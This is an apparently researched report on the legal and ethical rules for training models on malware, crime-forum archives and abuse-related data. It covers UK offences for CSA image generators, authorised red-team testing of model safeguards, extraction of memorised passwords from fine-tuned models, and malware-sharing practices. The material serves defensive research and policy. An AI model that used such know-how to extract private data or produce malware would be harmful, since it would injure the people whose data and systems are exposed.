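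A US federal appeals court has since loosened the rules for some artificial images. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes the October 2026 decision in *United States v. Anderegg*, which held that the constitutional right to free speech protects private possession of AI-generated abuse images if they show no real person and never leave the home. Judge John Lee invited the Supreme Court to revisit the 1969 and 2002 precedents that led to this result. The ruling is of little use to researchers, because their training data would include photographs of real children, and they work on institutional computers and share files with colleagues.

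### Models made to generate abuse images

The UK restricts tools for generating child sexual abuse (CSA) images as well as the images themselves. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". Similar sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. The term means a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" CSA images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to include both model weights and a website that runs the model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

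The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The Act became law on 29 April, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In May, possessing one of these models was still legal, although making, possessing or distributing the images it produced was illegal, according to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published that month.

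The factsheet describes offenders who train ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some of them sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered one web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Such a model could still produce new images of the same children after the known ones were deleted, which is a good reason to outlaw the model itself.

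According to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The Act contains no general exemption for them, so this assurance depends on the words "made or adapted for use". An all-purpose image generator probably falls outside that description even if its training data accidentally included abuse images, as LAION-5B did. A version fine-tuned to produce abuse images falls within it. The offence does not restrict a classifier that recognises abuse images, because it is not made to create them, but its developers must still obey the older laws on the images they train it with.

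People who come into contact with a prohibited model have several defences:

- A person who received it without asking for it is protected if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- A person who possessed or supplied it is protected if they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. This defence does not cover someone who made or adapted the model.
- Anyone is protected if they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. Intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, have defences for their own work.
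- An internet company that stores a user's upload commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

Except under the rule for internet companies, the accused has to prove the defence. A child-safety researcher who studies such a model might well be able to show that the work helped to prevent crime, but would depend on a court agreeing afterwards. Directors and managers are also personally liable if their organisation commits the offence with their consent or connivance, so a university or company has good reason to seek clearance beforehand.

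### Authorised testing

A developer can check an image model's safeguards by trying to make it produce illegal images, but if the safeguards fail, the test creates an illegal image. In November 2025 the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledged that companies trying to run such tests were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". A law meant to protect children therefore left developers unable to tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked.

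Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence would cover investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether it can do so. Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence under it until Parliament approves the regulations and the Secretary of State then authorises the testers.

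The UK Government wants to settle the details in regulations because it expects testing methods to change quickly. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and set fees to recover the scheme's cost. They may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Individual authorisations will not go before Parliament. The Act does not confine them to companies, so a university could in principle receive one.

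An earlier version of the power covered only testing image generators. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the government widened it to include other forms of child abuse, such as advice on grooming, along with extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. Including advice matters for language models, which can produce illegal text without producing a picture.

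The defence covers only testing and activities connected with it, so it would probably not protect a team that collected or artificially generated abuse images to train a detector. The offences listed in section 112 also do not include computer misuse or terrorism. A team testing whether a model writes malware needs special permission less, because liability under section 3A already depends on intention or belief.

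A team that copies only the text of dark-web forums could still collect prohibited material. UK law already prohibits possessing written advice on how to abuse children, unless the person has a legitimate reason or another defence. Section 75 of the 2026 Act, which was also not in force in August, extends this to advice on creating abuse images. The factsheet reports that in 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found such guides circulating among offenders, one widely shared on dark-web forums.

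### Terrorist material

Terrorism law matters most for collections of extremist posts, such as Cambridge's ExtremeBB. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. Courts have limited the offence to material that gives practical help, such as bomb-making instructions, so a forum post that merely praises an attack would not normally be covered.

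A person with a reasonable excuse commits no offence, and since 2019 the Act has expressly listed academic research as a reasonable excuse. The accused only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. Academic researchers are therefore in a much stronger position here than with abuse images. A company's security team cannot be sure that its work counts as academic, but it may still have a reasonable excuse because the Act's list is not exhaustive.

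The excuse covers collecting and holding the material, and it should extend to training a model on it in the course of research. Sharing the material falls under section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which prohibits distributing a terrorist publication while intending to encourage or assist terrorism, or being reckless about that effect. Section 2 has no specific exemption for academics, so a team could lawfully keep bomb-making manuals for study and still commit an offence by posting them online without controls. It is unsettled whether model weights that can reproduce those instructions count as a record or a publication.

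The UK's Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it an offence for anyone to fail, without a reasonable excuse, to report information that might help prevent an attack. A research project therefore cannot safely promise forum members confidentiality in every case. Universities UK, which represents the country's universities, advises them to register research on security-sensitive material and keep the files on secure university servers. These steps leave a record of the researcher's purpose but do not create a legal defence.

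### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person. A forum username can qualify, and so can an internet address. Collecting, storing, training on and sharing such data all count as processing, so the GDPR reaches every stage of a project. It applies to data that is already public, and it does not exempt research. It does relax several rules for researchers:

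- Reusing data for research counts as compatible with the purpose for which someone first collected it. A team that downloads a leak still needs a legal basis of its own, such as a public university's task of conducting research.
- Researchers may keep data for longer than would otherwise be lawful.
- They need not notify each person if that is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the research. They must protect those people in other ways, including by publishing information about the project.
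- They may refuse a request for deletion if it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards for research, such as collecting no more data than the project needs and replacing names with codes. Further conditions apply to sensitive details like health, religion and political opinions. Article 10 is a particular problem for studies of crime forums because it allows processing of data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A post in which an identifiable person boasts of a hack may well fall under that rule, so a team has to find a national law that permits its work.

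A model may still fall under the GDPR after its developer deletes the training data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use to extract it. Developers must document that the chance is insignificant, and saying that they deleted names from the training set would not be enough.

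According to the opinion, regulators may respond to unlawful training by fining the developer, ordering it to erase part of the dataset, or ordering it to erase the model itself. A team that fails to establish a legal basis at the start could therefore lose the whole model.

### A German university and its American partner

Suppose a German university copies posts from several crime forums, fine-tunes a language model to recognise new attack tools, and sends the weights to a partner university in the United States.

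Researchers first need lawful access to the data. German law prohibits bypassing a security barrier to reach data meant for others. Registering normally for a forum account probably complies, but using a stolen login does not. If a forum expects newcomers to contribute, researchers should refuse to supply working malware or stolen passwords, which could help someone commit a crime. If it charges a fee, they should check whether paying would violate sanctions.

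The team can keep malicious code from the crawl for defensive study, since section 202c requires an intention to prepare a crime, but it has no comparable freedom with abuse images. Collecting only text, as DarkBERT's developers did, avoids most of the danger of collecting such images. The team also has to assess the risks to the people in the data before it begins, record its legal basis, and identify the German law that lets it process information about offences. Filtering out personal details will probably be a substantial part of the work, given how many email addresses the Crime VIP researchers found on one forum.

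Copyright law probably permits copying the data. EU rules allow research organisations to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to the works. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied Germany's version of this exception to LAION, after a photographer objected to its use of his picture. It is unclear whether a researcher who joins an invitation-only forum under a false name has lawful access to its posts, though the forum's members are unlikely to sue.

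None of these laws prohibits the training itself. Section 202c does not cover the model because its purpose is detection, and the EU's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The laws also do not require the university to ask whether forum members could use the model to disguise their tools, so the researchers and their ethics board have to settle that question themselves.

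Whether the team can legally send the weights abroad depends largely on what the model has memorised. The team should try to extract names, addresses and passwords from it, using methods that a determined outsider might use. If the chance of success is insignificant, the weights are anonymous and the GDPR does not restrict their export. *Leaking LoRa*, which recovered passwords, suggests that a fine-tuned model may well fail this test. The university would then normally need to sign a contract with its partner on terms that the European Commission has approved, and to assess whether US law would undermine those terms. Export controls on intrusion software could also apply if the model can write attack code.

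A public release would be harder still, because Germany's federal data protection act allows researchers to publish personal data only if the people concerned consent or if publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary history. Many of the state laws that govern public universities have similar rules. If the model can reveal forum members' details, the university may be able to send it to one partner under contract but have no lawful way to upload it to Hugging Face.

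## How malware samples and crime-forum archives are shared

A team that may lawfully hold malware still has to decide who else can have a copy. Antivirus firms faced this decision long before anyone trained a language model on malicious code. Each firm needed the others' samples because it could not reliably detect a virus it had never examined. But anyone who received a live virus could release it, by accident or on purpose, so the firms' researchers exchanged samples only with people they trusted.

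### Exchange among vetted peers

*CARO* (Skulason, 1994) is a founding member's account of the Computer Anti-virus Research Organisation, an early group whose members shared virus samples. It began in December 1990 with fewer than ten members and had nearly 30 by 1994. They joined as individuals, so a member who changed jobs stayed in the group, and the old employer could not name a replacement. When members met, they connected their laptops, uploaded the viruses they had recently received and downloaded everyone else's.

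CARO's members voted on each candidate, and any one of them could veto an application. Candidates also needed enough votes in favour, and strangers usually failed because too many members abstained. CARO rejected known virus writers without discussion, along with anyone who distributed viruses freely or only wanted to collect them. Skulason conceded that the charge of elitism might have some truth, but he thought the system had kept the group working.

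Recipients also had to be careful about passing samples on. In WeLiveSecurity's *Giving samples to charity* (2008), David Harley of the antivirus firm ESET responded to a public request that a well-known product tester donate his samples to a free antivirus program. He explained that a tester may pass on a firm's samples only on terms the firm would accept. If he breaks that rule, the firm stops supplying him, and whoever he was supplying loses out too. The threat of losing future samples was enough to enforce the arrangement, so it did not always involve a contract.

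In *How to Share Malware Samples With Other Researchers*, Zeltser writes that individual researchers commonly send a sample in a zip archive with the password "infected". The password gets the file past antivirus scanners and makes it harder for the recipient to run it by mistake. Everyone in the field knows the password, so it doesn't protect against theft.

Firms exchange much larger batches. G DATA's *A modern sample exchange system* (2020) reports that recipients had to spend hours downloading and unpacking a batch before they could tell what it contained, and that much of it duplicated what they already had. The company proposed letting recipients choose individual files by hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. AMTSO, a standards body for antivirus testing, now runs an exchange that also includes test laboratories, emergency response teams and independent researchers.

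### The University of Calgary's course

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced an undergraduate course in which students would write viruses and other malware. John Aycock, the computer scientist in charge, argued that professionals who want to stop viruses should be able to write them. The trade journal Virus Bulletin strongly disagreed in *School without thought* (2003).

Much of the antivirus industry objected to a university course on writing viruses. eWeek's *Virus writing course stirs controversy* reports a joint statement by two professional groups, which argued that students could dissect the many existing viruses. Graham Cluley of the antivirus firm Sophos told Times Higher Education that there were already 80,000 viruses and the world did not need more escaping from universities. IT World Canada reported that Sophos's chief executive, Jan Hruska, said the company would not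 hire people who had written viruses, because good antivirus software requires very different skills.

The University of Calgary refused to drop its virus-writing course, which it expected 16 students to take. A news digest, *Univ. of Calgary Defends Decision to Offer Virus-Writing Course* (2003), lists the university's precautions. Students would work on a closed network in a locked laboratory, and no storage media could leave the room. At the end of the semester, staff would destroy removable media and wipe the hard drives. Students would also study ethics and law.

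These precautions addressed the risk of escape, but not the objection that students had no need to create new malware. That objection was hard to reconcile with the industry's own rules, because a university outside its circle could not expect to receive the firms' samples, although public collections offered some. The industry also had little power over outsiders, since it could refuse to hire the students but could not stop the course.

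Even then, one reader wrote to Virus Bulletin to disagree with its criticism and predict that such articles would force Aycock to stop. When the university added spam and spyware to its teaching in 2005, the response was warmer, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. The head of SurfControl, a filtering company, said he would rather hire an engineer who already knew how these things worked. This may not mean the industry had changed its mind about viruses, because spam and spyware do not normally copy themselves and are easier to contain.

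### Measurements, features and disarmed files

CARO could only admit people or keep them out, but a publisher of research data can also release information about malware without releasing anything that runs.

The most cautious option is to publish only measurements. Calleja and colleagues collected the source code of 151 malware samples dating from 1975 to 2015 and used standard software metrics, such as lines of code, to study how malware developed. They released the metrics but not the code. Thomas and colleagues praise this as a safeguard that still lets others reproduce the analysis. Defenders can study long-term trends with such a dataset but cannot build a detector from it, and attackers gain almost nothing. Other researchers can repeat the statistics, but they would have to find the original code to check the measurements.

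Extracted features reveal more. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, describe 1.1 million Windows programs through details such as the system functions a program calls and how often each byte value occurs. Anyone can download these descriptions and train a detector on them. Anderson and Roth gave three reasons for leaving out the programs:

- Copyright protects many of the benign ones, and VirusTotal prohibits customers from passing on files.
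- Antivirus labels may be proprietary, and VirusTotal restricts publishing them.
- People outside the security field might handle live malware carelessly.

Only the last of these is about the danger of malware. Copyright still limits EMBER2024, the larger successor to EMBER, and its developers cannot legally give benign files to teachers who ask for them.

Both datasets include the hash of every file, which researchers can use to find the original elsewhere. *EMBER*'s 2018 update left out 1.1 terabytes of raw programs, but these are available through VirusTotal, according to *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021). *RS-Del* (2023) used the published hashes of another dataset to get live malware from VirusShare, a public repository. A feature dataset with hashes is therefore also a catalogue of live malware. EMBER2024 lists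 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. An attacker might especially want to study these, though several products could detect each of them before the dataset came out.

Disarmed samples no longer run but are otherwise complete. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) presents a dataset of nearly 20 million Windows programs from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs. The dataset includes features for all of them and disarmed files for 9,919,251 malicious ones. Anyone can download it without applying. The publishers disarmed each file by changing two values in its header, the block of information that Windows reads before running a program. They withheld the benign files, again because of intellectual property.

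With whole files, defenders can invent their own features instead of relying on someone else's. The size of the dataset also makes its results more precise. If a detector wrongly flags a proportion p of benign files, and a test contains n of them, the relative error in measuring p is roughly

1 / √(np).

A company that scans millions of files a day needs a precise estimate of how often its detector flags benign files, and a larger test set gives a more precise one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one benign file in 10,000. On EMBER's test set, which has 100,000 benign files, it would produce about ten false alarms, and the estimated false-alarm rate would have a relative error of about 32 per cent. SOREL-20M's suggested test set has 2,834,441 benign files, which would reduce the error to about 6 per cent.

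Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) concedes that a skilled attacker might learn from the samples or rebuild some of them. However, the company expected that antivirus products would recognise most of the files and that the servers that once controlled them would be offline. It also published hashes to help other vendors recognise the files. Sophos's managers had opposed a course for 16 students in 2003. That is compatible with giving the public nearly ten million samples if the main objection is to creating new malware, since all of the samples had already been in circulation.

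Disarming a malware sample mainly prevents accidents. Anyone with the file can still read the program's instructions, and the dataset lists the hash of the live original.

### Live samples and forum archives under agreement

Some custodians release live malware or complete archives only to people they have approved. The Backstabber's Knife Collection, which Ohm and colleagues published in 2020, contains 174 malicious software packages that attackers had placed in public code libraries. Defenders can use the packages to test tools that screen such libraries, but attackers could also copy them easily, because many are in languages that people can read and edit directly. To prevent misuse, the collectors give access only to people who justify their request. Not all publishers of such packages restrict access. Datadog, a software monitoring company, posts the same kind of material openly, in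 archives with the usual password "infected".

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has a more formal system for CrimeBB, its archive of crime-forum posts. Pete and Chua report in *An Assessment of the Usability of Cybercrime Datasets* that applicants briefly describe their project so that staff can judge its relevance. The applicant's institution then signs a licence with Cambridge. Richard Clayton, the Centre's founding director, says in slides hosted by CAIDA that a project's purpose must be to tackle cybercrime. By 2025 the agreements covered 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries.

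The Centre shares data mainly to spare other academics from collecting it themselves, as Clayton (2021) explains in *WOMBIR Jan 2021*. It also tries to share recent data. Researchers often withhold a dataset until they have published their own results, but Clayton considers two-year-old data much less useful for studying cybercrime. The Centre therefore releases data that its own staff may not have examined yet. New posts may contain sensitive details that nobody has noticed, so protecting those details depends largely on the licence.

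Defenders can find early warnings in the archive. Pankow and colleagues cite one study in which forum members discussed new threats years before they appeared in official security reports, and another in which about a fifth of forum content was judged relevant to threat intelligence. An attacker could already read many of the posts on the forums, but the archive would add a searchable history, including material that may since have disappeared. The archive could also help someone identify forum members, since researchers have linked separate accounts through shared email addresses and cryptocurrency wallets. An agreement protects against this better than removing usernames would, because identifying details also appear in the text of the posts.

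A licence lets Cambridge hold someone responsible, but Cambridge still cannot retrieve a copy that has leaked. Licensing also slows research. In a survey by Pankow and colleagues, 23.1 per cent of respondents were dissatisfied with the Centre's response time, though some of the delay came from lawyers at the applicants' own institutions. Only 44 people completed the survey, and all of them had obtained an agreement, so it excluded anyone whose university had refused to sign.

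### Open posting

*RS-Del* used VirusShare, the largest public malware collection that Joyce and colleagues know of. It had 41,680,896 files available for download in early 2025. A student without a budget can download real malware there to test any kind of detector, although the site has no benign files for comparison. An attacker can download the same live files, but has to work out which are still useful.

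Thomas and colleagues found that some researchers had also republished leaked crime-forum databases, including private information, so that others could reproduce their work. The people in the data bear most of the risk, and copies cannot be recalled once they are shared. Thomas and colleagues recommend that researchers either name their source or share such data only with verified colleagues under written terms. None of the papers they reviewed had done so.

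### What followed the release of Zeus and Mirai

The source code of Zeus, which criminals used to steal banking details, leaked in 2011, and antivirus firms have reported many variants since. New Mirai networks also multiplied after Mirai's source code became public in 2016. Thomas and colleagues conclude that releasing source code often makes malware easier for others to use. They add that a leak can change how criminals do business, for example by encouraging them to rent out networks of infected computers.

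Criminals almost certainly used the released code, because analysts recognised it in later programs such as Citadel, which derived from Zeus. It is much harder to show that the releases increased total crime. Criminals had been buying Zeus as a kit for years before it leaked, and Mirai's operators had used it for some of the largest attacks then on record before its release. The code of BASHLITE, an older program for hijacking the same kinds of device, had leaked in 2015, so some of the people who adopted Mirai would probably have used something else if it had not been released.

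The number of new networks is also a poor measure of harm. Mirai's descendants competed for the same poorly secured devices, so several small networks might have replaced one large one. To estimate the effect of the release, researchers would need to compare attacks before and after it, and forecast what would have happened without it. That forecast would be difficult because the attacks had just made Mirai famous, which would have attracted imitators even without the release.

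Thomas and colleagues observe that source code sometimes becomes public around the time its author is prosecuted, as happened with a program called Agobot in 2004. A rise or fall in attacks at such a time could be due to the prosecution, the release or both.

Zeus and Mirai are still good reasons to be cautious about releasing source code. They are weaker evidence against releasing compiled or disarmed files, which take more skill to adapt. They also provide little evidence about controlled sharing, because nobody chose who received the code.

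### Whether attackers already have the samples

Publishers often reply that attackers already have malware while outside researchers do not. Sophos AI argues that criminals have easier, faster and cheaper sources of malware than its disarmed files. Sophos' *Sharing threat intelligence gives defenders an edge* adds that even security vendors have unequal access to data, and that independent researchers cannot build good detectors without that data. Joyce and colleagues note that independent researchers may be unable to afford a commercial malware feed.

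The argument that attackers already have the files is persuasive for old malware that has circulated widely. It is less persuasive for recent or rare samples, which criminals other than the author may not have. AMTSO says that nearly a third of the samples submitted to its exchange appeared there first, so publishing everything in such an exchange could spread malware that few people had. The argument also does not apply to private forum messages, whose release could harm people even if it taught criminals nothing.

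Ease of access matters as well. Pankow and colleagues summarise research on denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic and are sold online as a service. After Hack Forums closed the section where sellers advertised these services, attacks worldwide fell for 13 weeks. An FBI operation against 15 sites selling them in 2018 reduced attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. Customers could still have found other sellers, but the small inconvenience reduced attacks for a time. Using malware files takes more skill than buying a service, so restricting them may have a smaller effect. Still, a publisher should compare its dataset with what an ordinary attacker can easily get, not with everything that exists online.

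### Restricted data and reproducibility

Malware research has produced results that nobody could check. PE-Miner, an early and widely cited detector, was meant to catch more than 99 per cent of malware while wrongly flagging under 1 per cent of benign files. Its developers never published their benign files, and they kept some features secret under a confidentiality agreement. Anderson and Roth report that no real comparison with other detectors followed.

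A shared dataset can show that a detector works poorly. Adobe released a free malware classifier but not the roughly 116,000 files it was trained on. Most of the benign files came from Windows, and critics suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise Microsoft's software instead of harmless software in general. When Anderson and Roth tested it on *EMBER*, it missed much of the malware and produced a very large number of false alarms.

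Researchers cannot run some experiments with shared features alone. Anderson and Roth compared their own detector with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, so someone who has only the EMBER download cannot repeat the comparison. SOREL-20M includes malware files but no benign ones. A team that invents new features can use it to measure how much malware they catch, but needs benign files from elsewhere to measure false alarms.

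A dataset can also be too easy. *EMBER* counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products had flagged it, so it contained malware that the industry already knew well. Joyce and colleagues checked new files on VirusTotal within a day of their arrival and again at least 90 days later, which is how they found the malware that every product had missed at first. They measured their detector with a score called AUC:

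AUC = P(s(m) > s(b)),

where s is the detector's score, m is a random malicious file and b is a random benign one. The score was 0.9969 on ordinary malware and 0.9542 on the evasive files. The detector therefore ranked a benign file as more suspicious than a malicious one about 15 times as often. Researchers without continuing access to VirusTotal could not have built this test, but anyone can now use its features.

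CrimeBB is evidence that restricted data can still be widely used. Pankow and colleagues found 131 publications based on the Centre's datasets, 39 per cent of them by researchers unaffiliated with it. They also report that academic security researchers use these datasets much more than most open ones. That may be because few alternatives exist, and a count of publications does not measure how many of them checked an earlier result. When the Centre opened, Clayton told the University of Cambridge that researchers very rarely compared techniques on the same cybercrime data. The licences make such comparisons possible, which matters more as conferences begin to expect authors to share their materials.

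For reproducibility, a stable archive that another team can realistically obtain may be more useful than an open download that soon goes out of date, and a private dataset with no way to apply for access is the worst option.

### Where trained models would fit

A malware classifier like those released with EMBER2024 and SOREL-20M should be shared on about the same terms as extracted features. An attacker could use a downloaded copy to practise evading detection, but the features and training code are also public, so the attacker could train nearly the same classifier anyway. This reasoning doesn't apply if a company trained the classifier on private data, because releasing it would reveal something new about what the company's products can detect. It also doesn't apply to a language model that classifies forum posts. Such a model might have memorised names and passwords, so it needs at least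 as much protection as the forum archive.

A model that writes working malware is closer to openly posted source code, and in some ways is riskier. Sophos AI could point out that its samples were old, that their control servers were probably offline and that vendors could recognise them by their hashes, but none of this is true of newly generated code.

The form of the training data does not determine how dangerous the model is. SOREL-20M's disarmed files still contain their original instructions, so a developer could in principle train a malware generator on data that the publishers considered safe enough for anyone to download. Of the existing sharing arrangements, agreements are the easiest to apply to such a model, because a developer can license the weights to named institutions, as Cambridge licenses the CrimeBB data. Custodians of malware and forum archives would also need to specify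 in their licences whether a recipient may share a model trained on the data.

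## Review by ethics boards and conferences

Before a project using a forum archive or a malware collection starts, a university's ethics board may consider whether it should go ahead. A conference may consider the same question after the work is finished. This review is separate from the custodian's licence, which determines who may hold the data. Security conferences have taken on more of this work since 2021, after a board cleared a study of the Linux operating system that many researchers thought unethical.

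### Why boards pass over security data

Malware binaries usually fall outside an ethics board's scope because they involve no human subjects. A password list without usernames may also fall outside it, and a board may decide that posts on an open forum are not private.

The Common Rule, the US regulation that governs ethics board reviews, tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board can ask whether the researchers might expose a forum member's identity, but it has much less authority to ask whether criminals might use the finished model, which may be the larger danger.

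Boards may also lack the knowledge to judge a technical project. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, many of whom had dealt with a board. The interviewees reported that most boards could not advise on technical designs and usually did not review them in detail. One had seen authors tell a board as little as possible to get an easy approval. Others valued the process because a board had found flaws in their plans or suggested protections they had not considered.

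Some researchers have no ethics board to review their work, because such boards are rare at companies and at universities in some countries. One interviewee in industry obtained a review only because the project had university partners.

### The Linux "hypocrite commits" study

Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on much of the world's computing equipment. Experienced developers review each patch before accepting it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could get a vulnerability past these reviewers by hiding it in a small patch that seemed to fix something else. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

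The researchers tested their method on real Linux kernel developers without telling them. A timeline by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which the developer Pavel Machek (2021) quoted on the kernel mailing list, shows that patches sent under false identities began arriving on 4 August 2020. The fullest account of what followed is a statement by the programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the group of researchers who reviewed submissions to the symposium that accepted the resulting paper.

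According to the statement, the researchers sent five patches from two anonymous Gmail accounts. Three contained bugs, and the kernel developers accepted none of these, though not necessarily because they had noticed the bugs. The fourth was a valid fix and went into the kernel. The fifth was unrelated to the study, and the researchers had sent it from one of the accounts by accident.

Four reviewers rated the paper among the top 5 per cent of submissions. One briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. Because all four recommended acceptance, the committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting.

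In November 2020 the authors posted their abstract on Twitter, and other researchers objected that they had experimented on people. The conference chairs asked the authors to consult their university's ethics board, which found that the study was not human-subjects research and so was outside its jurisdiction. The conference committee then kept the paper. It later said that requesting this finding after the experiment was a mistake, since researchers should get one beforehand.

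The dispute grew in April 2021, when the same group sent the kernel developers patches from an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, banned the whole university from contributing. Developers then rechecked 435 of the university's earlier contributions. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The advisory board thanked 85 developers for this work, according to a reader's count in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

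The programme committee now investigated properly. It found that the authors had given their ethics board too little detail about the experiment, deceived the developers without debriefing them afterwards, and risked putting bugs into critical software. The committee could not agree on whether the developers were human subjects, but it agreed that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected, which the Menlo Report protects even when they are not research subjects. It also thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have been at least as informative and much less risky.

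The committee also judged the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading, and found that the experiment did not convincingly support the main claims. The chairs were planning a vote on retraction when the authors withdrew the paper. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project.

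Not everyone thought the harm was serious. One LWN reader compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff. Others replied that staff have usually agreed to such monitoring and a senior manager has authorised it, whereas nobody with authority over the kernel had approved this experiment.

The board decided only whether the project fell within its jurisdiction, but the conference treated that finding as an ethical judgment. A team that trains a model on malware could describe its plans fully and honestly and still receive the same finding, since the project may involve no human subjects. That finding would not establish whether the model was safe to build or release.

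### Research ethics committees

After the withdrawal, IEEE S&P announced a standing committee to review the ethics of submissions. It followed the example of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that had recently introduced ethics review. Authors and reviewers would flag a paper by ticking a box, and approval from a university board would not exempt it from review.

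In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues trace how ethics committees spread among security conferences. They analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. USENIX Security formed a committee in 2022, at first an informal group of 15 experienced reviewers. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) had one by early 2026. ACM CCS instead leaves ethical questions to the senior researchers who chair each subject area.

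Typically, one or two committee members read a flagged paper, ask the anonymous authors questions and make a recommendation. The conference's chairs make the final decision, and may choose to publish the paper with a statement of the ethical concerns on its first page. Readers can easily miss this statement, because authors often post their own copy elsewhere without it.

The flagging system would probably have caught the Linux paper, since one reviewer had noticed a problem but had no formal way to pursue it. The system is less useful when no reviewer notices a problem, so one researcher whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed suggested also checking a random sample of papers.

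A larger weakness is that these committees review work after it is finished. Rejection may deter other teams, but it does not delete a model that the authors have already uploaded, and they can submit the paper elsewhere. One interviewee knew of a paper that one leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

Several researchers in both interview studies wanted advice while designing a project. Interviewees in Sri Ramulu and colleagues' study suggested a body for the whole field, which might approve plans in advance, as sometimes happens in psychology. At least four of the senior researchers in Hantke and colleagues' study thought conference committees lacked the capacity to give early advice. A service of this kind had existed, but it closed because few people used it. Use may have been low because the teams that most need advice do not realise their work raises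 ethical questions.

### What security papers reported in 2024

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four leading conferences published in 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73 per cent). Of the rest, 270 had a section on ethics and 45 discussed it elsewhere. Only 36 named the Menlo Report, although 251 contained reasoning that matched at least one of its principles.

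Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (about 88 per cent) discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038 (about 21 per cent). Approval by a review board was mentioned in 99 of the human-subjects papers and 52 of the others. These figures are consistent with the interviewees' accounts of boards that rarely examine technical work, though some teams may have consulted a board without reporting it.

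The 839 silent papers are not evidence of 839 careless teams, for several reasons:

- Most of them presented theory, proofs, system designs or methods for finding flaws, and reported neither a specific vulnerability nor a study of people. Many may have had little to discuss.
- None of the four conferences required every paper to discuss ethics that year.
- Authors may have settled the ethical questions without writing about them. Interviewees described long discussions within their teams that never reached the published text, perhaps for lack of space.
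- Some teams drop an idea because they cannot find an ethical way to pursue it. One interviewee had quickly ruled out proposals to deceive cybercrime offenders. A decision like that produces no paper to count.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues may also have missed discussions phrased in unfamiliar terms. After the first 460 papers, only one person classified each paper, with spot checks on a tenth of the total. Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the same conferences and year for ethics-related terms and found them in 22.3 per cent. This is close enough to the 27 per cent that Sri Ramulu and colleagues found by reading to suggest that their overall finding is right.

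An ethics section does not prove good conduct either. As one interviewee pointed out, reviewers can judge only whether the authors have addressed the ethical issues in their write-up. The published totals also do not separate papers on malware or stolen data from the rest, so readers cannot use them to tell whether teams that handle such material are more careful than others.

### The Menlo Report's present status

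The US government's decision to archive the Menlo Report has little immediate effect, because the conferences that rely on it can continue to do so. But no official body is now revising the report, and it predates the training of large language models on criminal text.

Hantke and colleagues found that the leading security conferences did not mention the report in their calls for papers until 2022, ten years after its publication. Their interviewees considered it hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time. Sri Ramulu and colleagues still recommend it as a starting point but want more practical guidance, especially on vulnerable groups.

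Conference rules now supply much of that guidance. USENIX Security '26, held in August 2026, had the most detailed rules, and ACM CCS adopted them as its guide to community standards for 2026.

### The USENIX Security '26 ethics analysis

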